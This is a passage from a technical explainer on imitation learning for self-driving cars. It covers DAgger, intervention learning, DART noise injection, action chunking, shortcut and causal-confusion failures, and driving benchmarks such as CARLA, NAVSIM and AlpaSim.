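In a second experiment, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a cloned policy that stopped against one had no example of what to do next and often stayed stuck. DAgger eventually collected examples of these situations, and its policy learned to get out of them. That policy covered about 3,000 units of distance per stage out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

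A program can label any number of states, but labeling is hard for a person, who in step 3 must steer a car that does not respond. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) explains that people who cannot feel the effect of their commands respond late and then overcorrect. A person who turns the wheel and sees no change tends to turn it farther, so the label records a sharper turn than the person would make when driving. The network may also reach dangerous states while the person can only watch.

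### Learning from takeovers

Spencer and colleagues let the person take control instead. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, resembles the way a safety driver supervises an automated car:

1. The policy drives while a person watches. When the driving is no longer good enough, the person takes over, brings the car back and returns control.
2. The algorithm divides the drive into three kinds of data. It marks the policy's actions as good enough until shortly before the takeover, and the last stretch before it as bad. The person's own actions are examples to copy.
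3. The policy assigns a cost to each action and chooses the cheapest. Training adjusts the costs so that good-enough actions fall below a threshold, bad actions rise above it, and the person's actions cost less than the alternatives.
4. The algorithm adds the new data to the old, retrains the policy and starts again.

Suppose the threshold is zero. In a good-enough stretch, an action with a cost of 0.4 adds 0.4 to the loss, and an action with a cost of −0.2 adds nothing. In a bad stretch, an action with a cost of −0.2 adds 0.2. If the person's action has a cost of 0.3 and an alternative has a cost of 0.1, the loss is also 0.2, because the person's action should have had the lower cost.

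Expert Intervention Learning uses the uneventful stretches without the problem that Net-Scale's team had with DAVE, whose network learned from such frames to drive straight ahead. An action that the person lets pass only has to stay below the threshold, so the policy can still prefer a different one.

Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that had to round a sharp right turn without hitting anything. Each training drive lasted up to 70 steps. Plain behavior cloning still hit obstacles after 24 drives, or 1,680 steps of human control. The new method needed human control for 311 of 1,120 steps. A similar method that learns only from the person's corrections needed it for 223 of 560 steps, but its final policy weaved from side to side and its steering was about 60 percent jerkier, because most of its training data consisted of abrupt rescues.

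The result depends on the person's threshold for intervening. In simulations that varied this threshold with a program as the expert, intervening too soon wasted the expert's effort and kept the policy from seeing its own mistakes, while intervening too late left it almost no corrections to learn from. The tests also provide little evidence about learning from images, since the small car located itself with a laser scanner and a map, and chose among 64 preset paths. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot that learned from live takeovers and demonstrations within 15 minutes, one of them using raw color and depth images.

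### Adding noise while the expert drives

Another way to obtain real corrections is to disturb the vehicle while the expert controls it. In *DART* (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories), Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) add random noise to the expert's commands before the robot carries them out. The noise pushes the robot off course, and the expert steers it back. The training label is the expert's intended command, without the noise. This removes one of Pomerleau's objections to swerving, because the network doesn't learn to copy swerves caused by the noise.

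The noise should resemble the errors that the trained policy will make, which are unknown before training, so DART estimates them in rounds. It collects demonstrations, trains a policy, and measures how far the policy's commands are from the expert's. It then sets the noise to match, usually with an allowance for larger errors later, and collects more demonstrations.

Suppose a policy's steering errors on three frames are 0.002, −0.003 and 0.001 per meter. Their mean square is 0.0000047, so the matching noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0022 per meter. If the engineer expects the squared errors to be three times as large when the policy drives, the standard deviation rises to 0.0037.

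Laskey and colleagues found that DART performed as well as DAgger on four simulated walking and running robots. On the most complex, a humanoid, DART lowered the expert's reward by only 5 percent during data collection, whereas DAgger's early policies earned 80 percent less reward than the expert. In a test on a real robot that had to clear a path to a bottle in a crowded cupboard, four people gave 40 demonstrations with DART and 40 with behavior cloning. The robot succeeded 79 percent of the time with DART and 49 percent with behavior cloning. When the team doubled the noise allowance, success fell to 72 percent, perhaps because the disturbances were becoming too large for the people to handle.

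The theory behind DART assumes that noise does not change the expert's behavior, and the authors admit this may be false for people. The method also offers no benefit when a policy can copy the expert exactly and has enough data. Neither experiment involved a car. On an empty test track, adding small random steering disturbances would be an easy way to record real recoveries, but on a public road Pomerleau's safety objection would apply again.

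Zhang and colleagues showed in 2025 that a simpler method is enough in theory. It collects data only once, adding noise of a fixed size to some runs and none to the others. If the expert's control makes disturbances die away and the system behaves smoothly, the squared error while driving is at most a constant multiple of T times the error on the recordings. The method therefore avoids the exponential growth that Simchowitz and colleagues found, without querying the expert again.

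The training data needs both disturbed runs, which show how the expert corrects an error, and clean runs, which show the path the expert follows when nothing goes wrong. With disturbed runs alone, the policy can retain an error that grows with the noise, however well it fits the data. Recording the noisy command as the label, instead of the command the expert intended, is much worse. In tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, noisy labels ruined the policy at a noise level where clean labels improved it.

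Zhang and colleagues' plain noise performed as well as DAgger and DART on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, whereas Laskey and colleagues had found that untuned noise worked poorly. The amount of noise may partly explain the difference. Laskey and colleagues' untuned noise had a standard deviation of 1 in every control, while the largest noise in the HalfCheetah comparison changed each control by about 0.4. The clean runs may also have helped.

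### Committing to several actions at once

Action chunking trains on ordinary demonstrations and needs no corrective labels. The policy learns to predict the expert's next few actions from one observation. When driving, it carries out several of the predicted actions before using a new observation.

Zhang and colleagues prove that carrying out a chunk of several actions without looking again can reduce errors if the system is stable by itself, meaning that disturbances die away with no feedback from the policy. A policy that reacts at every step can amplify its own errors each time, and acting in chunks gives the system time to shrink them. With long enough chunks, the error while driving is at most a constant multiple of the error on the recordings, whatever the length of the task. Fairly short chunks can be enough, but the policy has to carry them out. Predicting a long sequence and using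 only its first action does not give the same protection.

In a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly increased the success rate. But on HalfCheetah, which is unstable without control, chunking severely hurt performance.

A car is closer to the unstable case when the policy outputs steering commands. At 20 meters per second, a constant curvature error of 0.001 per meter moves the car 20 centimeters sideways during a one-second chunk and 80 centimeters during a two-second chunk. A policy that outputs a path, as the later PilotNet does, fits the theory better because a separate controller corrects small deviations from that path. But the controller only follows the predicted path. An off-center car returns to the lane center only if the network predicts a path that leads there, so the network still needs examples of recovery.

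### A 2026 policy without synthetic recovery views

Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, tested how well behavior cloning works without these additions. The expert was the simulator's autopilot, and the policy trained on 448 recordings totaling about 3.3 hours. A program planned the recordings to include left turns, right turns and straight driving at each junction, and discarded drives that did not go as planned. Even so, 89 percent of the training examples showed straight driving, because a 30-second recording of a turn is mostly driving before and after the turn.

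The network has 1.36 million weights. Its input covers the last five time steps and includes a camera image, a laser scan, the car's speed and acceleration, and 25 points along the lane ahead. It outputs throttle, brake and steering commands 20 times per second. Its training used no shifted images, DAgger rounds or recordings made to teach recovery. Kieto later built a generator of recovery routes, but its first data came a week after the released policy.

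Kieto separates the results that come from logged measurements from those that come only from watching the policy drive.

| Finding | Type of evidence |
|---|---|
| Average steering error of 0.013 on a scale from −1 to 1 | Measured on recorded data |
| Turn detection score (F1) of 0.78, where 1 is perfect | Measured on recorded data |
| Hours of driving without a collision, on training routes and new ones | Observed |
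| Driving in a simulated town that was not in the training data | Observed |
| Returning to the lane after leaving it or the road | Observed |
| An early policy that followed the road after seven minutes of data and crashed in about one drive in ten | Reported by Kieto, with no run or data from that stage in the release |

The measured results are all open-loop and come from later parts of the same recordings used for training, so they test the network on new moments from routes it has already seen. The closed-loop findings are all observations made without fixed routes or failure counts, and the car was alone on the road. The network makes 72,000 decisions in an hour of driving, so hours without a collision would be strong evidence against severe compounding error in this setting if a logged test confirmed them.

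The policy may have learned to recover partly from the autopilot, which demonstrated small corrections because each recording started with the car up to 25 centimeters to one side and up to 3 degrees off course. It may also have relied on the 25 lane points, which are computed from the simulator's map and the car's exact position and give the policy the lane's position directly. The program had also drawn these points into the camera images. A policy that learned to steer toward the points could return from much farther away than 25 centimeters, much as pure pursuit does. Kieto has not tested the policy without the points.

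Kieto proposes a direct test of recovery that would start the car one, two or three meters off center, at angles of up to 30 degrees. The policy would pass if, within five seconds and without a collision, the car returned to within half a meter of the lane's center and 5 degrees of its direction, then stayed there for one second. Kieto has not yet run the test.

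## What the network learns to look at

Recordings show what the expert did but not why, so we cannot tell from them whether Kieto's policy steered by the lane points or by the camera image. When a driver brakes for a pedestrian, the same frame may also contain a crosswalk, a slowing car ahead and a lit brake lamp on the dashboard. A policy trained by behavior cloning can lower its loss by using any of these cues.

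A shortcut is a feature that predicts the expert's action in the recordings but is not a reason for it. A policy that relies on a shortcut works as long as the feature and the reason occur together, so testing it on more recordings of the same kind does not expose the problem. It fails when one occurs without the other.

### ALVINN's ditch and smeared pixels

In 1990 Pomerleau trained ALVINN on a dirt road that barely stood out from the ground around it but had a distinct ditch on its right side. The network drove well in the direction it was trained in, but in the other direction, with the ditch on the left, it swerved from one side of the road to the other. Pomerleau examined the hidden units and found only weak detectors for the road itself; the network had steered mainly by the ditch.

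This can happen even in a network with two weights. Suppose the first input measures the van's offset from the faint road edges, and the second measures the same offset from the ditch, three times as strongly. The correct action equals the first input, so any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 fit the recordings perfectly. Training from zero weights ends at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3, because the stronger input has the larger gradient, so 90 percent of the steering comes from the ditch. If the ditch input changes sign on the return trip, the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 times the correct action. ALVINN did better, since its weak road detectors still kept the van on the road.

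The smeared pixels in Pomerleau's altered images were another shortcut. Images that showed the van too far to the right had a smear on the right and a left turn as their label, so a smear on the right predicted a left turn. These smears do not appear in real driving. When Pomerleau removed this cue, the network's steering error fell from 3.5 output units to 2.2.

### Evidence that networks find the right features

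In most of Pomerleau's tests, the hidden units picked out sensible features. Networks trained on multi-lane roads developed detectors for the painted lines, and those trained on single-lane roads responded to the road's edges and to road-shaped areas of similar brightness.

PilotNet has too many units to inspect this way. In 2017 Bojarski and colleagues instead computed a map of the pixels that most influenced its steering:

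1. Average all the feature maps in each convolutional layer into one map.
2. Enlarge the averaged map of the last layer to the size of the one below it, and multiply the two position by position.
3. Continue down to the size of the input image.
4. Rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

The saliency maps come from multiplying the activity of the network's layers, so a pixel gets a high value only if it lies under strong activity in every layer. The maps highlighted lane lines and the bottoms of other cars but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. On a street without lane markings they highlighted the parked cars, and elsewhere they highlighted the grass at the road's edge. They also highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle, though as far as the team knew, the training data included no vehicles of that kind.

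Strong activity in a region does not prove that the region affects the steering, so the team tested this by moving only the highlighted regions of the image sideways. The steering changed in proportion to the shift, by nearly as much as when the whole image moved. Moving only the background had a much smaller effect.

The test is somewhat generous because the team first widened every highlighted region by 30 pixels. A single highlighted pixel would therefore move a patch 61 pixels across, in an input only 66 pixels high. The test also doesn't distinguish features that should guide steering from those that only correlate with it in the training data, so the ditch ALVINN relied on would have passed.

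Changing one object in a scene gives more specific evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on a planner that receives one camera image, the car's last four seconds of motion and a route instruction. Editing a green traffic light to red changed the planned path from driving on to stopping. Adding a stop sign shortened the path.

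They also trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the planner's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. They fed the planner 9,000 images, each paired with three route instructions and two motion histories. The image accounted for 14.3 percent of the variation in the features by itself and another 18.5 percent in combination with the other inputs. The remaining two-thirds came from the instruction and motion history without the image. These shares depend on which inputs the researchers chose to combine, so they do not measure how much the planner relies on its camera in traffic. When the researchers strengthened individual features, braking changed in the direction suggested by the image edits in 61 percent of cases, not far above the 50 percent expected by chance. All the tests were open-loop.

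### Causal confusion

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain the problem with two imagined networks. One sees the windshield and the dashboard, and the other sees the same image with the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks reach a low training loss, but the first learns to brake when the light is on, and since only braking turns the light on, it does not start braking for a pedestrian.

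In the recordings, the driver is braking in every frame in which the brake light is on. If someone switched the light on by hand, the driver would brake no more often than usual, perhaps in 5 percent of frames. Behavior cloning learns the correlation in the recordings. Once the policy drives, its own actions control the light, so the light no longer indicates whether there is a pedestrian ahead.

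De Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the observation in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, it appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The networks given this information matched held-out demonstrations very closely, and in Pong more closely than the networks without it, but they scored lower when they played. In some tasks they needed many more demonstrations to catch up, and in others they never did.

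A driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues cite, had the same result. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, a policy that also received the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one without them. But when it drove the car, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269), needed more than twice as many interventions (2.9 against 1.3) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

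To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues trained one network on random subsets of the input variables so that it could act on any subset. They then had it perform the tasks with different subsets and used the total reward to find the best one. Because 30 variables have about a billion subsets, the method scores each variable separately instead of testing every combination. It nearly closed the gap in the two control tasks within tens of trials. It also helped in all three games, but there another network first had to compress the images into 30 to 50 separate factors. The researchers did not test the method on driving, where trying wrong causes would risk crashes.

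Spencer and colleagues, whose bounds on covariate shift appeared earlier, dispute the causal explanation. They attribute the failure to ordinary covariate shift, made worse because the policy's actions affect its later inputs. On this view, expert actions for the states the policy reaches are enough, and identifying causes is unnecessary.

### Repeating the last action

In traffic, the easiest shortcut for the network is usually to repeat the previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it when the expert's actions change slowly and the network can infer past actions from its inputs, as LeCun and colleagues feared for DAVE.

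A recording of 30 seconds waiting at a red light and then 30 seconds of driving contains 1,200 decisions at 20 per second. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action gets 1,199 of them right, or 99.9 percent. Its one mistake is to stay stopped when the light turns green, so on the road it would never start moving.

Wen and colleagues looked for this behavior in six simulated robot tasks, none of which involved driving. They trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine actions. In all six tasks, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's, and the more predictable clones tended to earn less reward.

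Their remedy trains the policy against an opponent, a model that learns to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features. The policy learns features that make this prediction hard. The opponent also receives the current action, so the policy only has to discard information about the past that the current action does not already contain. On a simulated hopping robot, this more than doubled the reward, even though the error on held-out demonstrations rose about tenfold. The full method also more than doubled the reward on a walking robot, to 1,296, though the expert earned 2,428. On image inputs, the improvement was not significant.

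Driving policies can run into the same problem without seeing any past frames, because the car's current speed shows what the driver has been doing. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* calls this the inertia problem. A driver needs to know the speed to decide whether to accelerate. But in the recordings a stopped car almost always stays stopped in the next frame, so the network learns to stay stopped. In CARLA, as the training data grew, a larger share of drives failed because the car stopped and never tried to move again.

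The network in that study also predicted the car's speed from the image, which encouraged it to find visual cues such as open road or a green light. In a new town with new weather, this raised the success rate from 66 to 90 percent on empty streets and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic. In regular traffic it rose only from 54 to 56 percent, within the variation between runs. Some cars still failed to restart after stopping.

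Current planners can still rely on the car's own motion instead of the traffic around it. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a planner's camera images with stored impressions from earlier drives through the same place, which gave it information about the road but not the current traffic. On NAVSIM, which scores a four-second plan starting from a real recording, it got 91.1 points, compared with 93.7 for the planner with cameras. The recorded speed and acceleration often showed that the driver had already begun to brake. On Bench2Drive, where each drive starts from a standstill and the planner has to keep driving, it got only 34.7 points, compared with 61.0 with cameras.

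A different approach is to withhold the speed until the network has learned perception. *Learning to Drive in a Day*, a 2026 post by the research group KE:SAI that reuses the title of Kendall and colleagues' 2018 work, first trains the network only on perception, using labeled objects and road layouts. The next stage adds a planner that also receives the speed. The network also receives one image from a second earlier, because a single frame shows no motion and would leave the speed as the planner's only clue to motion. After training on about 1,800 hours of public driving data, the policy performed about as well as the best comparable imitation-only policies on six benchmarks. That result does not show how much the late introduction of speed contributed.

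### Steering at the next route point

Many CARLA policies receive their route as target points, positions in the middle of the lane, about 30 meters apart on average. The expert's path always goes through them. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) observed that policies with target points completed long routes although nothing in their training had taught them to recover from steering errors. The paper compares target points with simple commands such as "turn right", which do not show where the lane is.

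| Route input | Summary of the scene | Shifted images | Route completed | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | Average | No | 56% | 32 |
| Commands | Average | Yes | 54% | 35 |
| Target points | Average | No | 84% | 39 |
| Target points | Attention | No | 93% | 43 |
| Target points | Attention | Yes | 90% | 49 |

The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. Its spread across training runs was up to nine points, so only the larger differences in score are informative.

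When the researchers forced the car out of its lane, the policies planned a path straight to the nearest target point. If that point is close, the car returns to the lane center and its accumulated error disappears. If the point is around a corner, this behavior is dangerous. For example, if the target point is 20 meters ahead and 20 meters to the right, past a right-angle turn, the straight path passes 14 meters from the corner.

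The network relied on the target point as a shortcut partly because it averaged its scene features over all positions, which discarded the road's location while the target point's coordinates stayed exact. Replacing the average with attention, which lets the planner use features from particular places, roughly halved collisions with static objects. Adding shifted images cut them by another factor of five. This suggests that a network relies less on a shortcut when the relevant information is easier to use.

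That did not eliminate the problem. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, found that policies with better scene features still steered at a target point in the next lane, or even inside an obstacle, and ignored the traffic. They attributed this to a single point giving too little information about the route, and to the network receiving it in a small final stage, after processing the scene. Removing that stage and feeding in the point earlier raised the driving score from 34 to 41 on Longest6, a benchmark with routes of about two kilometers. Using three target points instead of one raised it to 42, a gain within the noise, but gave a clearer gain of two points on Bench2Drive. These models had already learned from an expert that the team had redesigned to be easier to copy.

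The improved policy also strayed from its route more often because it no longer snapped back toward the points. The demonstrations did not teach recovery, and the shortcut had been making up for that.

KE:SAI withholds target points until its third training stage. Even then, it drops each of three points with 91 percent probability, so about three quarters of the examples (0.91³) have none. With the same computing budget, this worked better than giving the planner the points from the start.

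### Can more varied data remove shortcuts?

Pomerleau addressed the ditch problem by training the network on a wider variety of situations. In the two-weight example, this works completely, because w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 are the only weights that fit every frame once the recordings include the return trip. But training takes about nine times as long to reach those weights if the return trip supplies 1 percent of the frames instead of 10 percent.

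Added data helps when it separates the shortcut from the real reason for an action. More dirt roads would not have removed ALVINN's smears, because the program put them into the altered images from every road. More city driving does not change the share of frames in which a stopped car starts to move. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, 10 hours of demonstrations gave better results than 50 or 100 in most conditions, because the extra hours mostly repeated common situations. The policy also reacted better to car models and colors that appeared often, so added data needs to vary in appearance as well as maneuvers. Giving rare actions more weight, as Antonelo and colleagues did at traffic lights, changes the balance without new recordings.

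In some designs, no data can keep the network from learning a shortcut. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a robot controller in which part of the training target can be copied exactly from the input, so copying is the exact solution to the training problem. According to the paper, researchers have fixed the known shortcuts one at a time, and no one has shown that a fix for one works on another. The general remedy it lists is querying the expert, as DAgger does, but this is resource-intensive.

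If a copycat network sits at a green light for eight seconds, DAgger collects 160 frames of a stopped car that should be moving, and the expert labels each one "accelerate", whereas the original recording contained one such frame. In tests by Wen and colleagues, DAgger scored higher than their offline method on all six tasks. It used 1,000 expert queries on five of them and 500,000 on the most complex.

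## Measuring how well an imitator drives

A network that repeats the driver's last action can match the driver's actions in 99.9 percent of a recording, yet stay stopped at a red light after it turns green. Comparisons between an imitator and its expert therefore depend on the measure used. Some measures only compare the imitator's actions or planned path with the expert's. The expert scores perfectly on these by definition, so no imitator can do better. The expert upper bound concerns driving quality, so testing it requires measures that apply equally to both, such as collisions, progress and distance from the lane center.

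### Likeness to the expert

Testers usually measure how closely a steering network matches the expert by averaging the squared or absolute difference between its steering and the expert's on recorded frames. For a policy that plans a path, they usually use average displacement error, which is the average distance between the planned and recorded positions at the same moments.

KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) describes a recorded driver traveling at 100 kilometers per hour. A policy that plans to stay in the lane at 70 falls another 8.33 meters behind the recording every second. Over four seconds, with a point every half second, its average displacement error is 8.33 × 2.25 = 18.75 meters. A second policy keeps the speed but swerves 1.8 meters to the right, off the road, and its error is 0.90 meters. This measure treats a meter along the lane the same as a meter across it, although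 a car has far less room sideways.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues measured how well steering error predicts driving performance. They trained 45 networks in CARLA, varying the design, the loss and the amount of data, from 0.2 to 80 hours. The networks only steered, while the expert program set the speed. They measured the networks' steering error on recordings, then had the networks drive 25 trips in a town and weather absent from the training data.

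| Measure of steering error | Recordings | Correlation with share of trips completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | Front camera | 0.39 |
| Mean squared error | Front camera, with noise added to the expert's steering | 0.54 |
| Mean squared error | Three cameras | 0.77 |
| Mean absolute error | Front camera | 0.61 |
| Share of frames with the wrong choice of left, straight or right | Front camera | 0.65 |

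The correlations are negative, since a larger error goes with fewer completed trips, but the table omits the minus signs. A correlation of 0.39 means that steering error accounts for about 15 percent of the variation in success, and 0.77 means about 59 percent. These figures may be somewhat low, because Codevilla and colleagues first dropped the half of the results with the highest error, and a narrower range usually weakens a correlation.

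The two side cameras pointed 30 degrees to the left and right. Their images resemble what the front camera would show if the car had turned off course, so they test whether the network can steer back. This is why adding them helped so much.

Two of the networks had similar steering errors, yet one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The one that crashed usually turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. Such a mistake lasts a second or two and barely changes an average over hours of driving. Weighting the errors by speed, or adding them up over several steps, did not raise their correlation with driving performance.

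### Autonomy and distance between takeovers

Bojarski and colleagues scored DAVE-2 by the share of time it could steer without help:

$$\text{autonomy}=\left(1-\frac{\text{number of interventions}\times 6\ \text{seconds}}{\text{elapsed time in seconds}}\right)\times 100$$

"End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars" counts each intervention as six seconds of lost autonomy, the assumed time for a person to take control, re-center the car and restart the system. Ten interventions in 600 seconds therefore give an autonomy of 90 percent.

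The team counted interventions in their replay simulator, using three hours of recordings that covered about 100 miles of driving in New Jersey. A model of the car's motion turned the network's steering into the car's next position. Human drivers are not always centered, so the team marked the lane center in the videos by hand and counted an intervention each time the simulator reset the car at one meter from that center. The formula therefore measures driving quality, because it doesn't penalize a network for steering differently from the driver as long as the car stays near the center.

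The score is 100 percent even for a car that stays 90 centimeters off center for the whole trip. It also leaves out speed, which the network does not control, and hitting another car does not count as an intervention. The six seconds counted for each intervention are an assumption. With three seconds, the same network would score 95 percent instead of 90.

The team's 98 percent figure for its road test is a different measurement, the share of time the car actually steered itself. If each takeover had lasted six seconds, 98 percent would mean one takeover every five minutes.

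Large improvements also look small when autonomy is a percentage near 100. PilotNet went from 10 to 500 kilometers between highway takeovers, also called disengagements, but at 100 kilometers per hour this would raise its autonomy only from 98.3 to 99.97 percent.

Distance between takeovers shows improvements clearly, but measuring it requires long tests. At PilotNet's level, a car would have to drive about 5,000 kilometers to record ten takeovers, enough to estimate the rate to within about a third. The result also depends on the roads and on how early the safety driver steps in, and an overcautious takeover counts as much as one that prevents a crash.

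### Driving score on short and long routes

On routes with junctions and traffic, a policy can fail to finish as well as crash. The driving score, which is route completion multiplied by an infraction penalty, reflects both. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives it as the main measure in the simulator's public competition. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists typical penalty factors of 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A policy that finishes the route but hits one car and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

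A policy that stops halfway through a route without an infraction scores 50. Competitors noticed that ending a route early could raise their scores, and the CARLA team changed the penalty in March 2025, so newer scores can't be compared with older ones.

Because the penalties multiply, the score also depends heavily on route length. Suppose a policy always finishes its route but hits vehicles at random, once every two kilometers on average. Its average score is 97 on a 150-meter route, 67 on a two-kilometer route, and about 9 on a 12-kilometer route.

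The best version of the policy by Nguyen and colleagues scores 95 on Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes of about 150 meters, and 62 on Longest6 v2, which has 36 routes of about two kilometers. Their expert, a program with access to the simulator's internal state, scores 97 and 73. The imitator thus appears to have nearly caught up with its expert on the short routes, but it is 11 points behind on the long ones. The gap is also wide in Bench2Drive's success rate, the share of routes completed without any infraction, which is 87 percent for the imitator and 97 percent for the expert.

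The ranking of policies can also change between benchmarks. HiP-AD, another planner in the same comparison, scores 87 on Bench2Drive, ahead of its rival SimLingo with 85, but only 7 on Longest6 v2, where SimLingo scores 22. Scoring rules also affect results on a single benchmark. Wang and colleagues give the example of a planner that scores 66 on Bench2Drive's routes when slow driving lowers the driving score and 74 when speed is reported separately.

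### NAVSIM's four-second plan

CARLA's graphics differ from real camera images, so many researchers prefer to test on recordings. The NAVSIM benchmark uses recordings but does not compare the planned path with the driver's. The policy receives real sensor data from one moment and plans the next four seconds. A controller then steers a simulated car along that plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The policy gets no new images and cannot change its plan.

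*NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, calls the result the PDM Score, or PDMS. For each scene, *NAVSIM* (2024) defines it as:

$$\text{PDMS}=NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,EP+5\,TTC+2\,C}{12}$$

- NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise.
- DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise.
- EP is progress along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner with exact knowledge of the scene could safely achieve.
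- TTC is 0 if the car comes too close to a collision, judged by the time until impact at its current speed and direction, and 1 otherwise.
- C measures comfort, based on acceleration and how abruptly it changes.

A safe, comfortable plan with 80 percent of the possible progress scores (4 + 5 + 2) ÷ 12 = 0.92. A plan that leaves the road scores 0, however close it stays to the recorded path. The published score is the average over all scenes, times 100. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against averaging the components before applying the formula, because a plan that fails in one scene loses all its points there. For one planner in the NAVSIM paper, this shortcut gives 80 instead of the correct 84.

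Wang and colleagues compared PDMS, the NAVSIM score, with closed-loop driving scores on Bench2Drive for eight planners. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90. For displacement error, they report a correlation of −0.36 over seven planners, though the values they list give about −0.14. With so few planners, neither displacement-error figure is distinguishable from zero. The main exception to the agreement between PDMS and closed-loop scores was SafeDrive, a cautious planner that came third on NAVSIM, with the best collision record, but fifth on Bench2Drive, where planners lose points for driving too slowly.

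Eight planners are a small sample, and PDMS shares a limitation of open-loop tests, since the policy never has to correct its errors. Those errors also have only four seconds to grow. A second version of the benchmark adds another four-second plan that starts from a computer-generated view near the end of the first. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that this two-stage test correlates strongly with closed-loop scores over eight seconds.

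### Why human drivers score 94.8

NAVSIM also scored the human drivers' recorded paths, which averaged 94.8. The drivers had no at-fault collisions, never left the road and kept a safe distance in every scene, so here the average score can be calculated from the average subscores: (5 × 87.5 + 5 × 100 + 2 × 99.9) ÷ 12 = 94.8. The drivers lost nearly all the missing points on progress, where they reached 87.5 percent of what the rule-based planner could achieve.

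The planner that sets the standard for progress has the exact positions of all vehicles, while a person may slow down because a truck blocks the view. The human drivers' score therefore does not mean that they made mistakes 5 percent of the time. A policy could score higher than they did just by going faster where the planner rates it as safe.

The perfect safety record is partly a result of how the scenes were chosen. The benchmark excludes every scene in which the human path scored below 80, since such scores often came from labeling errors, and the easy scenes in which holding a constant speed and direction scored above 80. Before this filtering, the human score was 91. The recorded traffic also suits the human path, because the other drivers were responding to that car. If a policy pulls out earlier than the person did, the recorded cars will not make room for it.

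*Driving on Registers* (2026) reports a score of 94.6 for DrivoR, a camera-only planner. This matches the human drivers' score on this test, but DrivoR has not been shown to drive as well as they do.

### Photorealistic closed-loop tests in 2026

Newer simulators build a three-dimensional model of a street from recordings and generate the camera view from wherever the policy steers the car. Bojarski and colleagues' simulator instead treated the ground as flat. *Cam2Sim* (2026) describes a test of a DAVE-2 network in a three-dimensional reconstruction of a street with three bends, parked cars and no lane markings.

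In 2026, KE:SAI, NVIDIA and a Hong Kong research group organized a public competition based on the AlpaSim simulator. KE:SAI says the private test set has thousands of scenes from ten countries. Policies must run in 16 gibibytes of graphics memory and should produce a new plan every tenth of a second. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) lists November 16 as the final submission deadline.

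AlpaSim, as described in *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gives a policy zero for a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or strays four meters or more from the route. Otherwise the score depends on the policy's progress relative to the recorded driver's, with full marks at 80 percent. DrivoR had the highest PDMS of the planners compared in the paper, 93.7, but it scored only 35 out of 100 on AlpaSim and got zero in half of the 433 scenes. KE:SAI's baseline planner had a lower PDMS, 88.6, but scored 77 on AlpaSim.

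The baseline had trained in AlpaSim and DrivoR had not, so unfamiliar images may explain part of the gap. *Argus* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 50 for DrivoR on the same track, the better of its results with two vehicle controllers. The paper's best policy scored 87 and averaged 2.8 kilometers between collisions or road departures that it caused. That distance is not comparable with PilotNet's 500 kilometers, because AlpaSim includes turns and crossing traffic, while PilotNet's figure comes from highway driving without them.

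Photorealistic tests also rank the same policies differently. Gao and colleagues' policy beat KE:SAI's baseline 91 to 77 on AlpaSim, in scenes they had also used to tune it. The two were level on a second simulator, HUGSIM, and the baseline won 55 to 49 on a third, Odyssey, where it received points along the recorded route. When *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) replaced AlpaSim's reconstructed images with images from a generative model, the ranking of four types of policy stayed the same. This suggests that the ranking does not depend on one image generator, but both versions were simulations.

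The other cars in AlpaSim's competition scenes repeat their recorded movements, so a car behind will not brake when the policy does. According to Gao and colleagues, the scoring ignores traffic lights, so running a red light lowers the score only if it leads to a collision. A recorded human driver who caused no incident gets full marks by definition, so the test can show that an imitator drives worse than that person, but not better.

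## Human and algorithmic experts as teachers

NAVSIM and AlpaSim measure policies against human drivers, but most of the policies that researchers test in CARLA learned by imitating programs. Such a program can use sensors or data that the trained network lacks. Pomerleau's formula, for example, calculated steering from the exact position of ALVINN's artificial roads. An expert with this extra information is called privileged, and the policy that copies it is called the student.

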